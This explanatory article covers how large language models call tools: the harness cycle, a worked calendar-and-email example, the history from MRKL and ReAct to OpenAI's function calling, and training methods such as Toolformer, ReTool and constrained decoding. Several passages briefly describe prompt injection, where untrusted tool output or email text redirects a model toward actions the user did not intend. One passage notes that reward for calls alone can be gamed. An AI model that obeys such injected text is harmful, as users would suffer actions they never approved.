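# Tool use and function calling in large language models: one interface for memory, search and action

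## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes which token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end of its output. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all produce their answers this way. A model can write a convincing sentence about today's weather in Paris, or write that it has sent an email, but by itself it can't look up the weather or send the email.

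Function calling, which many developers call tool use, lets a language model use functions outside itself by writing text. These functions, or tools, might search the web, read a file or make a payment, and a developer describes them to the model. When the model writes text in an agreed format that names a tool, other software runs the function and returns the output to the model as more text. This one interface can give a model memory, search, calculation and the ability to act in the world.

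A language model can draw only on what it learned in training and on the text in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes standard models as static because their knowledge stops with their training data and they struggle with live information, exact computation and interaction with outside systems. A model also keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the program behind it sends the earlier messages again with every new one.

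### The call cycle

That program is the harness. It sends text to the model, acts on what comes back, and may be anything from a commercial chat application to a page of script. One tool call takes the harness and the model through five steps:

1. The harness sends the user's message together with a tool definition for each available tool. A definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
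2. The model writes either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a piece of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Then its output stops.
3. The harness reads the call, checks it and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the output, the tool result, to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model continues from the longer text, with an answer or with another call.

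The model requests a tool call, and the harness executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says "The model never runs anything on its own," and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* also leaves execution to the developer's application. The model receives only the function's definition and, later, its result, not its code, so the wording of the definition matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets.

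Between the second step and the fourth, no part of the model sits waiting. The harness may fetch a result in a tenth of a second, or hold the call overnight until someone approves it. Either way the model then starts afresh, from a text that happens to include its own earlier call. (For models that reason at length before they answer, OpenAI and Google also require a harness that manages the history itself to send back a record of that reasoning, or the thread breaks.)

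By default, the model makes the choice in the second step. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the context does not already contain the answer; it responds directly to questions about stable knowledge. Developers can override this default. OpenAI's interface lets them require a call, require a particular function, limit the model to a subset of functions, or rule out calls altogether. Anthropic advises against using tools for jobs such as summary and translation, which a model can do from training alone, because every call adds at least one round trip.

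The check in the third step can be very simple. Google's sample code looks up the requested name in a list of known functions and raises an error if it finds no match. Some calls fail even earlier. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight fairly small open models on a benchmark of Python function calls and found that on average 3.4% of outputs did not parse as code. Those do no damage, since nothing can run them. When a function fails, the harness can return the error as the tool result, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag for this purpose, so that the model can write a corrected call. A call with the right format and the wrong date passes all of these checks. (How developers train models to produce the format in the first place is a later subject.)

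### An example: moving a meeting

Suppose a user types "move my meeting with Anya to tomorrow and let her know", and the harness offers three tools. `read_calendar` lists the events between two dates, `update_event` changes an event's start time, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced function calling to OpenAI's developers, also uses a `send_email` function. Its first example turns a request to email Anya about coffee into a call to that function with a recipient and a body.

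The definition of `update_event` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Changes the start time of an existing calendar event.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "description": "ID from read_calendar"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. 2026-10-08T15:00"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"]
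  }
}
```

The other two have the same structure. None of the tools has an argument for whose calendar or email account to use, because the harness can already identify the logged-in user. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in anything that their code can supply. The model has no clock, so the harness also puts today's date, 7 October 2026, into the context.

The user's sentence contains neither an event ID nor Anya's address. A model that handles the request well therefore begins by reading:

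```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "read_calendar",
 "arguments": {"from": "2026-10-07", "to": "2026-10-08"}}
```

The harness queries the calendar service and adds the result to the conversation:

```json
{"call_id": "call_1", "output": [
  {"event_id": "ev_318", "title": "Budget review",
   "start": "2026-10-07T15:00", "attendees": ["anya@example.com"]}
]}
```

The shared ID ties the result to the call. Field names vary from one provider to another (Anthropic puts the arguments under `input`, Google under `args`), but the parts are the same. The harness now sends everything again, and the model writes its second call:

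```json
{"id": "call_2", "name": "update_event",
 "arguments": {"event_id": "ev_318", "start": "2026-10-08T15:00"}}
```

The user never gave a time, so the model guessed three o'clock. That is a reasonable guess because the meeting was at three today and tomorrow's calendar is empty, but another model might have asked. Anthropic says its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice a missing argument and ask for it, while Sonnet models may fill in a plausible value. In Anthropic's example, a weather tool requires a location, the user asks only what the weather is, and the model fills in New York.

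The calendar service reports success, the harness sends the conversation a third time, and the model writes:

```json
{"id": "call_3", "name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "anya@example.com",
  "body": "Our budget review has moved to tomorrow, Thursday, at 15:00."}}
```

Once the mail server's confirmation is also in the context, the model answers the fourth request in plain text, telling the user that the meeting is now tomorrow at three and that Anya knows. The harness finds no tool call in the answer, so it shows the text on the screen.

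One short instruction has taken four requests to the model, each of which included the three tool definitions. OpenAI inserts definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the context, where they count against the context limit and are billed. As a loose guideline, it suggests that a model start a turn with fewer than 20 functions. Anthropic adds its own system prompt, 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5, to any request with tools. A developer can let the provider store the conversation instead of resending it each time, but OpenAI still charges for all earlier input tokens in the chain, according to documentation quoted by a user in *Responses API*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

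A model can also write several calls in one output. If the model in this example had written `update_event` and `send_email` together, three requests would have been enough. But Google describes parallel calls as suited to independent functions, and here the email depends on the calendar update. If the calendar service rejects the change, a harness that runs both calls at the same time will still send Anya an email saying that the meeting has moved.

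### Structured output, automatic retrieval and agents

A model can produce JSON without causing anything to run. With structured output, the developer supplies a schema and the model answers in that format. In an example from OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the model extracts an event's name, date and participants from a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday. The same object could serve as the arguments of a tool that creates calendar events, but here no calendar changes. The difference is in whether the harness stores or displays the object or runs a function with it. Developers have used structured output and function calling interchangeably from the start. Among the uses in its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed a function for extracting people's names, birthdays and locations from a Wikipedia article, which need not do anything because the developer only needs its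 arguments.

In automatic retrieval, the harness fetches information without a request from the model. For example, it might paste the week's calendar above every message from the user, including messages that have nothing to do with meetings. Ye and colleagues describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches outside text before the model answers, as a precursor of tool use. With a tool call, the model's output determines whether to look something up and what to look for. This helps when the need for a lookup becomes clear only halfway through a task, but the model may also fail to request a lookup it needs.

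An agent is a model that runs in a loop of tool calls and results until a task is done. In Anthropic's description, the loop has one condition, which is that as long as the model's output stops for a tool call, the application runs the tools and continues the conversation. By that definition, the meeting example is already a small agent, which goes through the loop three times before it answers. Longer tasks use the same mechanism, but a mistake can affect more steps because each call builds on earlier results. If `read_calendar` had returned two meetings, each with a different person named Anya, and the model had picked the wrong one, the update and the email would both have been wrong, even though both calls were correctly formatted.

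### Tools that read and tools that change something

Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* divides the uses of the feature into fetching data and taking action. The meeting example includes both. If `read_calendar` runs with the wrong dates, the model gets a useless list and can try again. If `update_event` moves the wrong meeting, someone has to move it back, but an email sent to the wrong Anya can't be undone. Ye and colleagues argue that a system should estimate how likely a call is to be correct before running it, citing irreversible errors such as mistaken money transfers and deleted data.

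The basic format has no field that records whether a function changes anything. OpenAI's function definition, for example, contains only a type, a name, a description, parameters, and a setting that enforces the schema. The description may mention that a function changes something, but it is text for the model to read, and a harness that treats all calls alike will send an email with no more checks than it uses to open a calendar. So the developer has to build the distinction into the harness, for instance as a list of tools that need a person's approval. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. In the meeting example, the harness would hold the third call, show the user the draft to Anya, and run `send_email` only if the user approves.

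Tool calls that only read information also have effects. A search query sends some of the user's words to an outside service, and the results enter the context, where they can influence every later call.

### Who runs the tool

The developer defines all three tools in the example and runs their code, and Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool traffic is of this type. Other tools run on the provider's machines. Anthropic runs web searches, fetches web pages, executes code in an isolated environment, and searches large collections of tool definitions for a suitable one. For these calls, its servers act as the harness. A single request from the developer may set off several searches, and the response usually arrives with the searches complete and the answer written. If this inner loop reaches its limit on the number of rounds, the response comes back with a "paused" status, and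 the developer has to send the conversation again to continue.

In a mixed arrangement, Anthropic publishes a tool's schema and trains Claude on it, but the developer's application still executes each call. Anthropic does this for shell commands, file editing, memory notes and the control of a desktop or browser. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than with custom tools for the same job, but it gives no figures. Third parties can also run tools on separate servers, which applications reach through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools.

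Who can block a tool call depends on where the tool's code runs. A developer's own harness can inspect, log or refuse a call to `update_event` before the calendar changes. When a web search runs on the provider's servers, the developer normally sees the query only after the search has finished.

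## How did function calling come about?

Language models could write fluent text before they had any standard way to request something from other software. In 2020, a developer who wanted GPT-3 to use a calculator had to write a program that detected a sum in the model's prose and extracted the numbers. By 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT could operate a web browser, but no other tool. Researchers and companies developed most of the present interface between May 2022 and June 2023, when they tried several ways to turn a model's text into something a program can run.

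### A router in front of a calculator

In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) made an early case for connecting language models to outside modules. They worked at AI21 Labs, which had its own large language model, Jurassic-1. They pointed out that such models have no access to today's exchange rate or a company's client list, and that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers well but gave nonsensical answers with four digits. They saw no practical way to train all of this into a model. Fine-tuning a large model for one task makes it less versatile, and adding a task to a model trained on many means retraining it on all of them, or it forgets the earlier ones.

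MRKL (pronounced "miracle", for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language) uses a neural network called a router to send each input to the expert module that suits it best, or to a general language model if no expert fits. An expert might be a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. In function calling, the language model itself chooses which tool to use.

The difficulty was turning a user's words into input for the tool. A calculator needs an operation and two numbers, but a user may write that they had a dozen balls and dropped one. Karpas and colleagues tested whether a seven-billion-parameter Jurassic model could learn to extract the numbers and the operation. They used prompt tuning, which left the model unchanged and trained only ten artificial tokens placed in front of the input. After training on 40 additions of single-digit numbers, the system scored 100%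 on additions with up to nine digits. GPT-3, which had to work out the sums itself, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. The argument for the design was that the model only had to copy the numbers into a calculator, which hardly gets harder as the numbers get longer.

Changes in wording caused far more errors. With ten worked examples in its prompt and no tuning, the same model also scored 100% when the numbers were written in digits. When they were written in words, its accuracy on addition fell to 62% for four-digit numbers and zero for nine-digit numbers, while the tuned version stayed at 95% or above. On the phrasing "The sum of x and y is", the untuned model scored 22% and the tuned one 99%. But a router tuned only on digits got 16% of problems in words right, and one tuned only on single operations almost always failed when a question combined a sum with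 a product.

Karpas and colleagues concluded that developers should train the router separately for each module and test it rigorously. That can work for a calculator, but every new tool then needs its own training data.

### Thoughts, actions and observations

In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the language model chose its own actions, without a router, and wrote down its reasoning between them. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and tool calls separately before ReAct.

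In a ReAct run, the text alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The model first writes a thought that it needs each magazine's founding date. It then writes an action, `search[...]`, with the first magazine's name in the brackets. The harness looks up the name on Wikipedia and adds the opening sentences of the article as an observation. The model writes a new thought about what it has read and goes on to the second magazine.

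Yao and colleagues describe this as enlarging the set of actions the model can take. At step *t* an agent has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, which contains every observation and action so far, and picks an action from a set *A*. ReAct replaces *A* with *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *A* changes or queries the environment and returns an observation. A thought from *L* returns no observation and only extends the context, so the next step starts from (*c<sub>t</sub>*, thought).

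In the main experiments, the researchers put a few hand-written examples of the format in the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B and did no further training. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The table compares ReAct with the same prompts without thoughts ("actions only"), chain of thought (reasoning without tools), and systems trained for each task.

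| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) | ALFWorld, success (%) | WebShop, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better without Wikipedia than with it. To find out why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops of repeated thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and taking a majority vote over 21 chains of thought if it had no answer after seven steps.

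The ALFWorld result looks much stronger, although 71% is the score of the best of six prompts. The average was 57%, and the worst prompt scored 48%, which still beat the best actions-only run. For each type of task, the six prompts differed only in which two of three worked examples they contained and in what order. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the model's success in ALFWorld to how closely the examples resembled the test problems, and finds that replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. The spread in Yao and colleagues' scores fits that criticism. The criticism is a reason to doubt that written thoughts made the model a better planner, but the loop of action and observation works the same way whatever the thoughts contribute.

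### Why free text made a poor interface

In ReAct, an action is a line of ordinary text that the harness has to recognise. `search[...]` is easy because it has one argument and a closing bracket. The meeting example from the previous section would be harder. If the model writes `send_email[anya@example.com, Hi Anya, our review has moved]`, a harness that splits the arguments at commas finds three. The model might also put the subject line before the address, or write "I'll email Anya now" and leave out the brackets. A person would understand each of these, but a simple parser would fail or, worse, run the wrong action.

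The examples in the prompt create another problem. In them, an observation follows each action, so an observation is the most likely text to come after an action. Unless the harness cuts off the output in time, the model will write the observation itself, and the run will continue from an invented search result.

Developers could patch these faults with stricter instructions or more forgiving parsers, but the format still depended on how well the model imitated a few examples. Yao and colleagues found that smaller models imitated them badly. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Toolformer, published a few months later, also trained a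 model to write calls into its text. Both results suggested that models should learn the format in training.

### ChatGPT plugins

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI brought tools, which it called plugins, to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) loosely compares them to "eyes and ears" for a language model.

To build a plugin, a developer wrote two documents. The first, an OpenAPI specification, is a standard machine-readable description of a web service and listed the service's operations and their parameters. The second, a short manifest file, pointed to the specification and gave the plugin one name and description for people and another for the model. When a user switched on a plugin, OpenAI put its documentation into the context, and the model used that text to determine when and how to call the service. Plugins therefore needed no router trained on each tool and no worked examples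 of each task. The first plugins came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack.

OpenAI ran two plugins itself and restricted both. The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter ran Python in an isolated environment without internet access. Third-party plugins could do more. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found ways to use unprotected plugins to send fraudulent emails and for prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source acts as an instruction to the model.

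Developers built thousands of plugins, but the product lasted about a year. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, a technology site, OpenAI attributed the decision to the adoption of GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build themselves. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes the company as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. Gizmodo reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, and that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down. None of these explanations involves a fault in the underlying mechanism, which OpenAI kept.

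OpenAI later revived the name "plugin". In December 2025 it opened ChatGPT to outside developers' apps (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). In July 2026 it combined apps and plugins on the basis of the Model Context Protocol, according to Alpic, a software vendor. A plugin is now a package of connected apps and written instructions for a task. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* also says that people replacing a custom GPT, the feature that had replaced the original plugins, may be able to move its instructions and knowledge into a plugin.

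### The June 2023 interface

Plugins worked inside ChatGPT. On 13 June 2023, less than three months after plugins launched, OpenAI gave developers a similar ability for their own software, called function calling. Developers could describe functions in JSON Schema in a new `functions` field of the request and ask for a particular one in another field, `function_call`.

OpenAI had also fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to detect when a user's message needs a function and to answer with JSON that fits the function's signature (its name, its parameters and their types). In an example from the announcement, the model turns a question about how many orders a company called Acme placed last month into a database query. Earlier harnesses had to look for an action in the model's prose. Now the call had named arguments, so a comma in an email to Anya no longer mattered.

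Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, described the feature on the day of its release as effectively the ReAct pattern, with models fine-tuned to carry it out. That is a fair description of the loop, but the new interface didn't require the model to write a thought before each call. OpenAI claimed only that the method was more reliable and published no error rate. Fine-tuning makes well-formed JSON likely but doesn't guarantee it.

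In the announcement, OpenAI warned of a risk that is still relevant. It pointed to a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data in a tool's output contained instructions for the model to perform actions the user had not intended. Willison noticed that this is prompt injection, though the announcement doesn't use the term. OpenAI called the problem an open research question and advised developers to take information only from trusted tools, in addition to the user confirmation described in the previous section.

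The advice about trusted tools is hard to follow for some of the most useful ones. A developer can trust the code that reads an inbox but can't control what strangers write in their emails. Asking the user to confirm an action can stop that action, but it doesn't prevent the model from being misled.

### From single calls to calls inside reasoning

OpenAI announced the next changes at its developer conference on 6 November 2023. The new GPT-4 Turbo could call several functions at once, according to E2B, a company that sells infrastructure for running AI-written code. E2B also reports that OpenAI added a setting to ensure the model responds with valid JSON, because developers had struggled with invalid output. The setting solved only part of the problem, since valid JSON can still have the wrong fields.

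OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) also introduced the Assistants API, which combined function calling, the code interpreter and document search, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* describes. Developers could now use functions that ran on their own machines alongside OpenAI's tools, an early form of today's division between developer-run and provider-run tools.

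Other companies adopted the same pattern. *Tool Use & Function Calling*, an online primer, dates Anthropic's version to April 2024 and describes Google's Gemini interface as another variation. The companies never settled on one format, as Lambert notes, so software written for one provider needs some translation before it works with another.

Reasoning models brought back ReAct's written thoughts, which the 2023 interface had left out. These models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could call tools while reasoning. It could search, read the result and search again if something was missing, all before the user saw an answer. Lambert regards this as ReAct's idea scaled up with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. o3 learned from its own attempts which calls were worth making, rather than copying a handful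 of examples as ReAct did.

According to Lambert, providers usually drop this reasoning from the context when the user sends a new message, to reduce costs. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, keeps it across turns. Runs have also become much longer. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA because more steps didn't help, whereas one training attempt by Kimi K3 can include thousands of tool calls.

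Recent products also follow the cycle's order less strictly. With GPT-6, which came to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, a user can start reading an answer while the model is still thinking or using tools, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A week earlier, OpenAI began letting supported plugins start a task when something changes in a connected app. If the user in the meeting example set this up for their inbox, a reply from Anya could start a new round of tool calls without another message from the user.

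## How does a model learn to make well-formed calls?

OpenAI's 2023 interface gave developers separate fields for messages, functions and arguments, but the model still only continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation points out. Tool definitions, messages, calls and results must therefore all go into one text, and the model has to learn where in that text a call belongs and how to write one.

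### From JSON to tokens and back

A chat template converts the messages and tool definitions from the harness into one text. It separates the parts with special tokens that the model's developers reserve for this purpose. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified*, a developer passes in an ordinary Python function that looks up a city's temperature, and the library turns it into a JSON schema for the template.

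OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use a format named Harmony. vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser*, the documentation for a program that reads this format, shows the layout of a call. With the markers described in words, the call that moves Anya's meeting would be:

```
(channel marker) commentary to=functions.update_event
(data-type marker) json
(message marker) {"event_id": "ev_318", "start": "2026-10-08T15:00"}
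(end-of-call marker)
```

"Commentary" is one of several output channels, and the answer to the user goes into another. When the model writes the end-of-call marker, the software stops generating, so the model can't invent the tool result, as it could in ReAct. A parser then turns the tokens back into the structured fields that the developer sees. OpenAI publishes code for converting between fields and tokens in both directions.

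A model learns one particular template in training and performs worse when prompts depart from it. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, OpenAI warns companies hosting the models that wrongly formatted prompts lead at least to worse function calling. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a thread on the Hugging Face page of gpt-oss-120b, a user reports that even the template published with the model differed from OpenAI's specification, mostly around tool calls.

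### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Many early tool-using models learned from examples that people had written or labelled. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had the model produce its own. They took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a large collection of web text, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. They then made training examples in three steps:

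1. A prompt with a few examples asks the model to insert calls into a passage. The researchers keep the positions where the model gives the call-opening marker a high enough probability, and sample several calls at each.
2. They run all of these calls.
3. They keep a call only if its result makes the text that follows easier to predict.

The last step uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that really come next. For a passage *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x<sub>n</sub>* and a call at position *i*, the weighted loss is

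*L*(*z*) = −Σ<sub>*j* ≥ *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*−*i*</sub> log *p*(*x<sub>j</sub>* | *z*, *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x*<sub>*j*−1</sub>)

where *z* is extra text in front of the passage and the weights *w* shrink to zero after five tokens. *L*<sup>+</sup> is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*<sup>−</sup> is the loss with no call at all or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. (A question can sometimes give away its own answer, and such a call shouldn't count as useful.) The researchers keep the call if

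*L*<sup>−</sup> − *L*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that they set for each tool.

One of their passages reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The call divides 400 by 1400 and returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 10% without this result and 80% with it. Its loss on that token then falls from 2.30 to 0.22. The first token after the call has a weight of one third, so this token alone lowers the weighted loss by 0.69, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0.

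The filter measures how much a call improves the model's predictions, and a call can do that without being useful to a reader. In a passage about a "fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned an article about a song, and the loss still fell by 0.92. Calls that passed the filter were also rare for some tools. At a threshold of 1.0, the method produced 60,974 examples with a Wikipedia search and only 994 with the calculator.

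After fine-tuning on these examples, Toolformer solved 40.4% of the arithmetic word problems in the ASDiv test set. The original GPT-J solved 7.5%, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%. GPT-3 did better on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, with 65.9% to Toolformer's 48.8%. Schick and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the search engine and to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed query.

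Toolformer also called its tools less readily than you would expect from its headline scores. With ordinary decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in one test set. The researchers raised this to 100% by starting a call whenever the call-opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens, and they allowed only one call per input to prevent loops.

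Toolformer's method would not teach a model to move a meeting, which requires passing an event ID from one tool to another. It generated each call independently, so the training data had no examples of one tool's output becoming another's input. The model learned to use five specific tools and could not use a new one by reading its definition. The method also runs thousands of sampled calls, which is harmless with a calculator but would send real emails with `send_email`.

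### Training on example conversations

Function calling requires a model to use tools that first appear in its context. OpenAI has not explained how it trains for this, but *How LLMs are trained for function calling*, a 2025 blog post, pieces together how several open models were trained. Their developers used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output.

The developers of NexusRaven, an open model from 2023, took functions from existing code and had a language model describe each one and write a user request that would need it. They then listed similar functions beside the right one, so that NexusRaven had to read the definitions to choose. For example, a calendar's `update_event` might be listed with `create_event` and `cancel_event`. Meta's description of its Llama 3 training suggests much the same approach. For tasks with several calls, the developers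 of xLAM 2 generated conversations between fictional users and agents and had language models check them.

A model picks up the format quickly from such examples, but it takes longer to learn when a call is worth making. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, studied this process by training Qwen3 reasoning models to run Python code in the middle of their reasoning. Before this training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 66% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 58% when it was offered Python, even though it made almost no calls.

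The researchers therefore trained the models on solutions from a stronger "teacher" model. Two candidate teachers both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but used Python differently. One wrote many short snippets that built on earlier results, while the other wrote a few long programs. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter student on 16,000 solutions from each. The student trained on short snippets made 29 calls per problem and needed 37,200 tokens. The other student made 1.2 calls, needed 68,300 tokens, and was less accurate. A teacher's test score is therefore a poor guide to whether a smaller model can copy its way of working.

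Supervised training also made one model worse at working without tools. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on solutions with code dropped from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME when it had no tool. It kept writing programs, made up their output, and in 44% of cases ran out of space before it finished. Adding solutions without code to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

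*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to run Python on mathematics problems, and ran the model's code during each attempt. An attempt earned +1 if the final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. Making a call or writing code that ran earned no extra reward, because a model can learn to collect such rewards without solving the problem.

A complete attempt mixes text from two origins. The model writes the reasoning and the code, and the interpreter supplies the output. Feng and colleagues mask the interpreter's tokens, which means that they leave them out of the loss. Added to their training objective, known as PPO, the mask gives

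*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *m<sub>t</sub>* · min( *ρ<sub>t</sub> A<sub>t</sub>*, clip(*ρ<sub>t</sub>*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A<sub>t</sub>* ) ]

*θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the model wrote token *t* and 0 if a tool returned it. The ratio *ρ<sub>t</sub>* compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model made the attempt. The advantage *A<sub>t</sub>* measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond 1 ± *ε*, so that a single update doesn't change the model too much.

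A successful attempt to move Anya's meeting contains the text `ev_318` and "Budget review", which came from the calendar service. Without the mask, training would make the model more likely to invent such entries itself. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still learns to use what a tool returns. The mask also follows from the mathematics. The calendar's reply to a given query doesn't depend on *θ*, so training can't improve it.

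GRPO, which Cheng and colleagues describe, is a common way to calculate the advantage. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the advantage is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Every token that the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless call in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the call that solved the problem.

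Feng and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, all tested on two years of AIME:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7 | – |
| Text-only examples, then text-only reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Examples with code, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

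The full method took 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the text-only version. By the end, the model used code on nearly 98% of the problems, and its answers had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Because failed code returned an error message, the model also learned to correct its own programs. The supervised stage had already taught it to mark code for the interpreter, and reinforcement learning mostly improved how it used that ability.

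Cheng and colleagues also rewarded only correct answers, but found that training could easily collapse. They started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the supervised examples, and only the run that started after 8 remained stable. After one pass, the model called Python often and badly, and reinforcement learning amplified the habit. The 16-pass model started with a higher score than the 8-pass model, but the researchers think it had overfitted to its teacher. They also attribute the collapse to tool results, which are text the model would not have written itself and can lead it to produce very unlikely tokens. Masking excludes this text from the loss, but the model still reads it as context.

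The final 30-billion-parameter model averaged 81.9% over five sets of competition problems with Python and 72.8% without it. The Qwen3 model it started from scored 67.1% without tools. The new model reached 99.2% on AIME 2025, so that test can show almost no further progress.

Both projects used one tool and problems whose answers a program can check. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward for the final answer is too coarse when a model must choose among several tools and fill in varied arguments, so they design more detailed rewards. That need not contradict the mathematics results, where the model had one tool and the code was the argument. Hu and colleagues also list work beyond mathematics, such as Search-R1, which trains a model to use search in the same way. To train a model to move meetings, a developer would need a practice calendar and a program to check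 that the right meeting had moved.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding can guarantee the format that training only makes likely, by blocking every token that would break it. Let *p*(*v*) be the model's probability for token *v* at a given step. The software that runs the model works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid call. If *V* is the set of those tokens, the software sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

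*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *V*</sub> *p*(*u*) for *v* in *V*, and *p*′(*v*) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a tool named `set_oven` takes a number and a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The table gives made-up probabilities for the unit after the model has written the number. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Next token | "Set it to 400 F": before | After | "Set it to gas mark 6": before | After |
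|---|---|---|---|---|
| `celsius` | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| `fahrenheit` | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| `F` | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `gas` | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All others | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the request is for 400 F, the constraint prevents the model from writing `F`, which it might well have done otherwise and which the tool would have rejected. The model instead writes `fahrenheit` 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases, it makes a valid call that sets the oven to the wrong temperature, 400 degrees Celsius.

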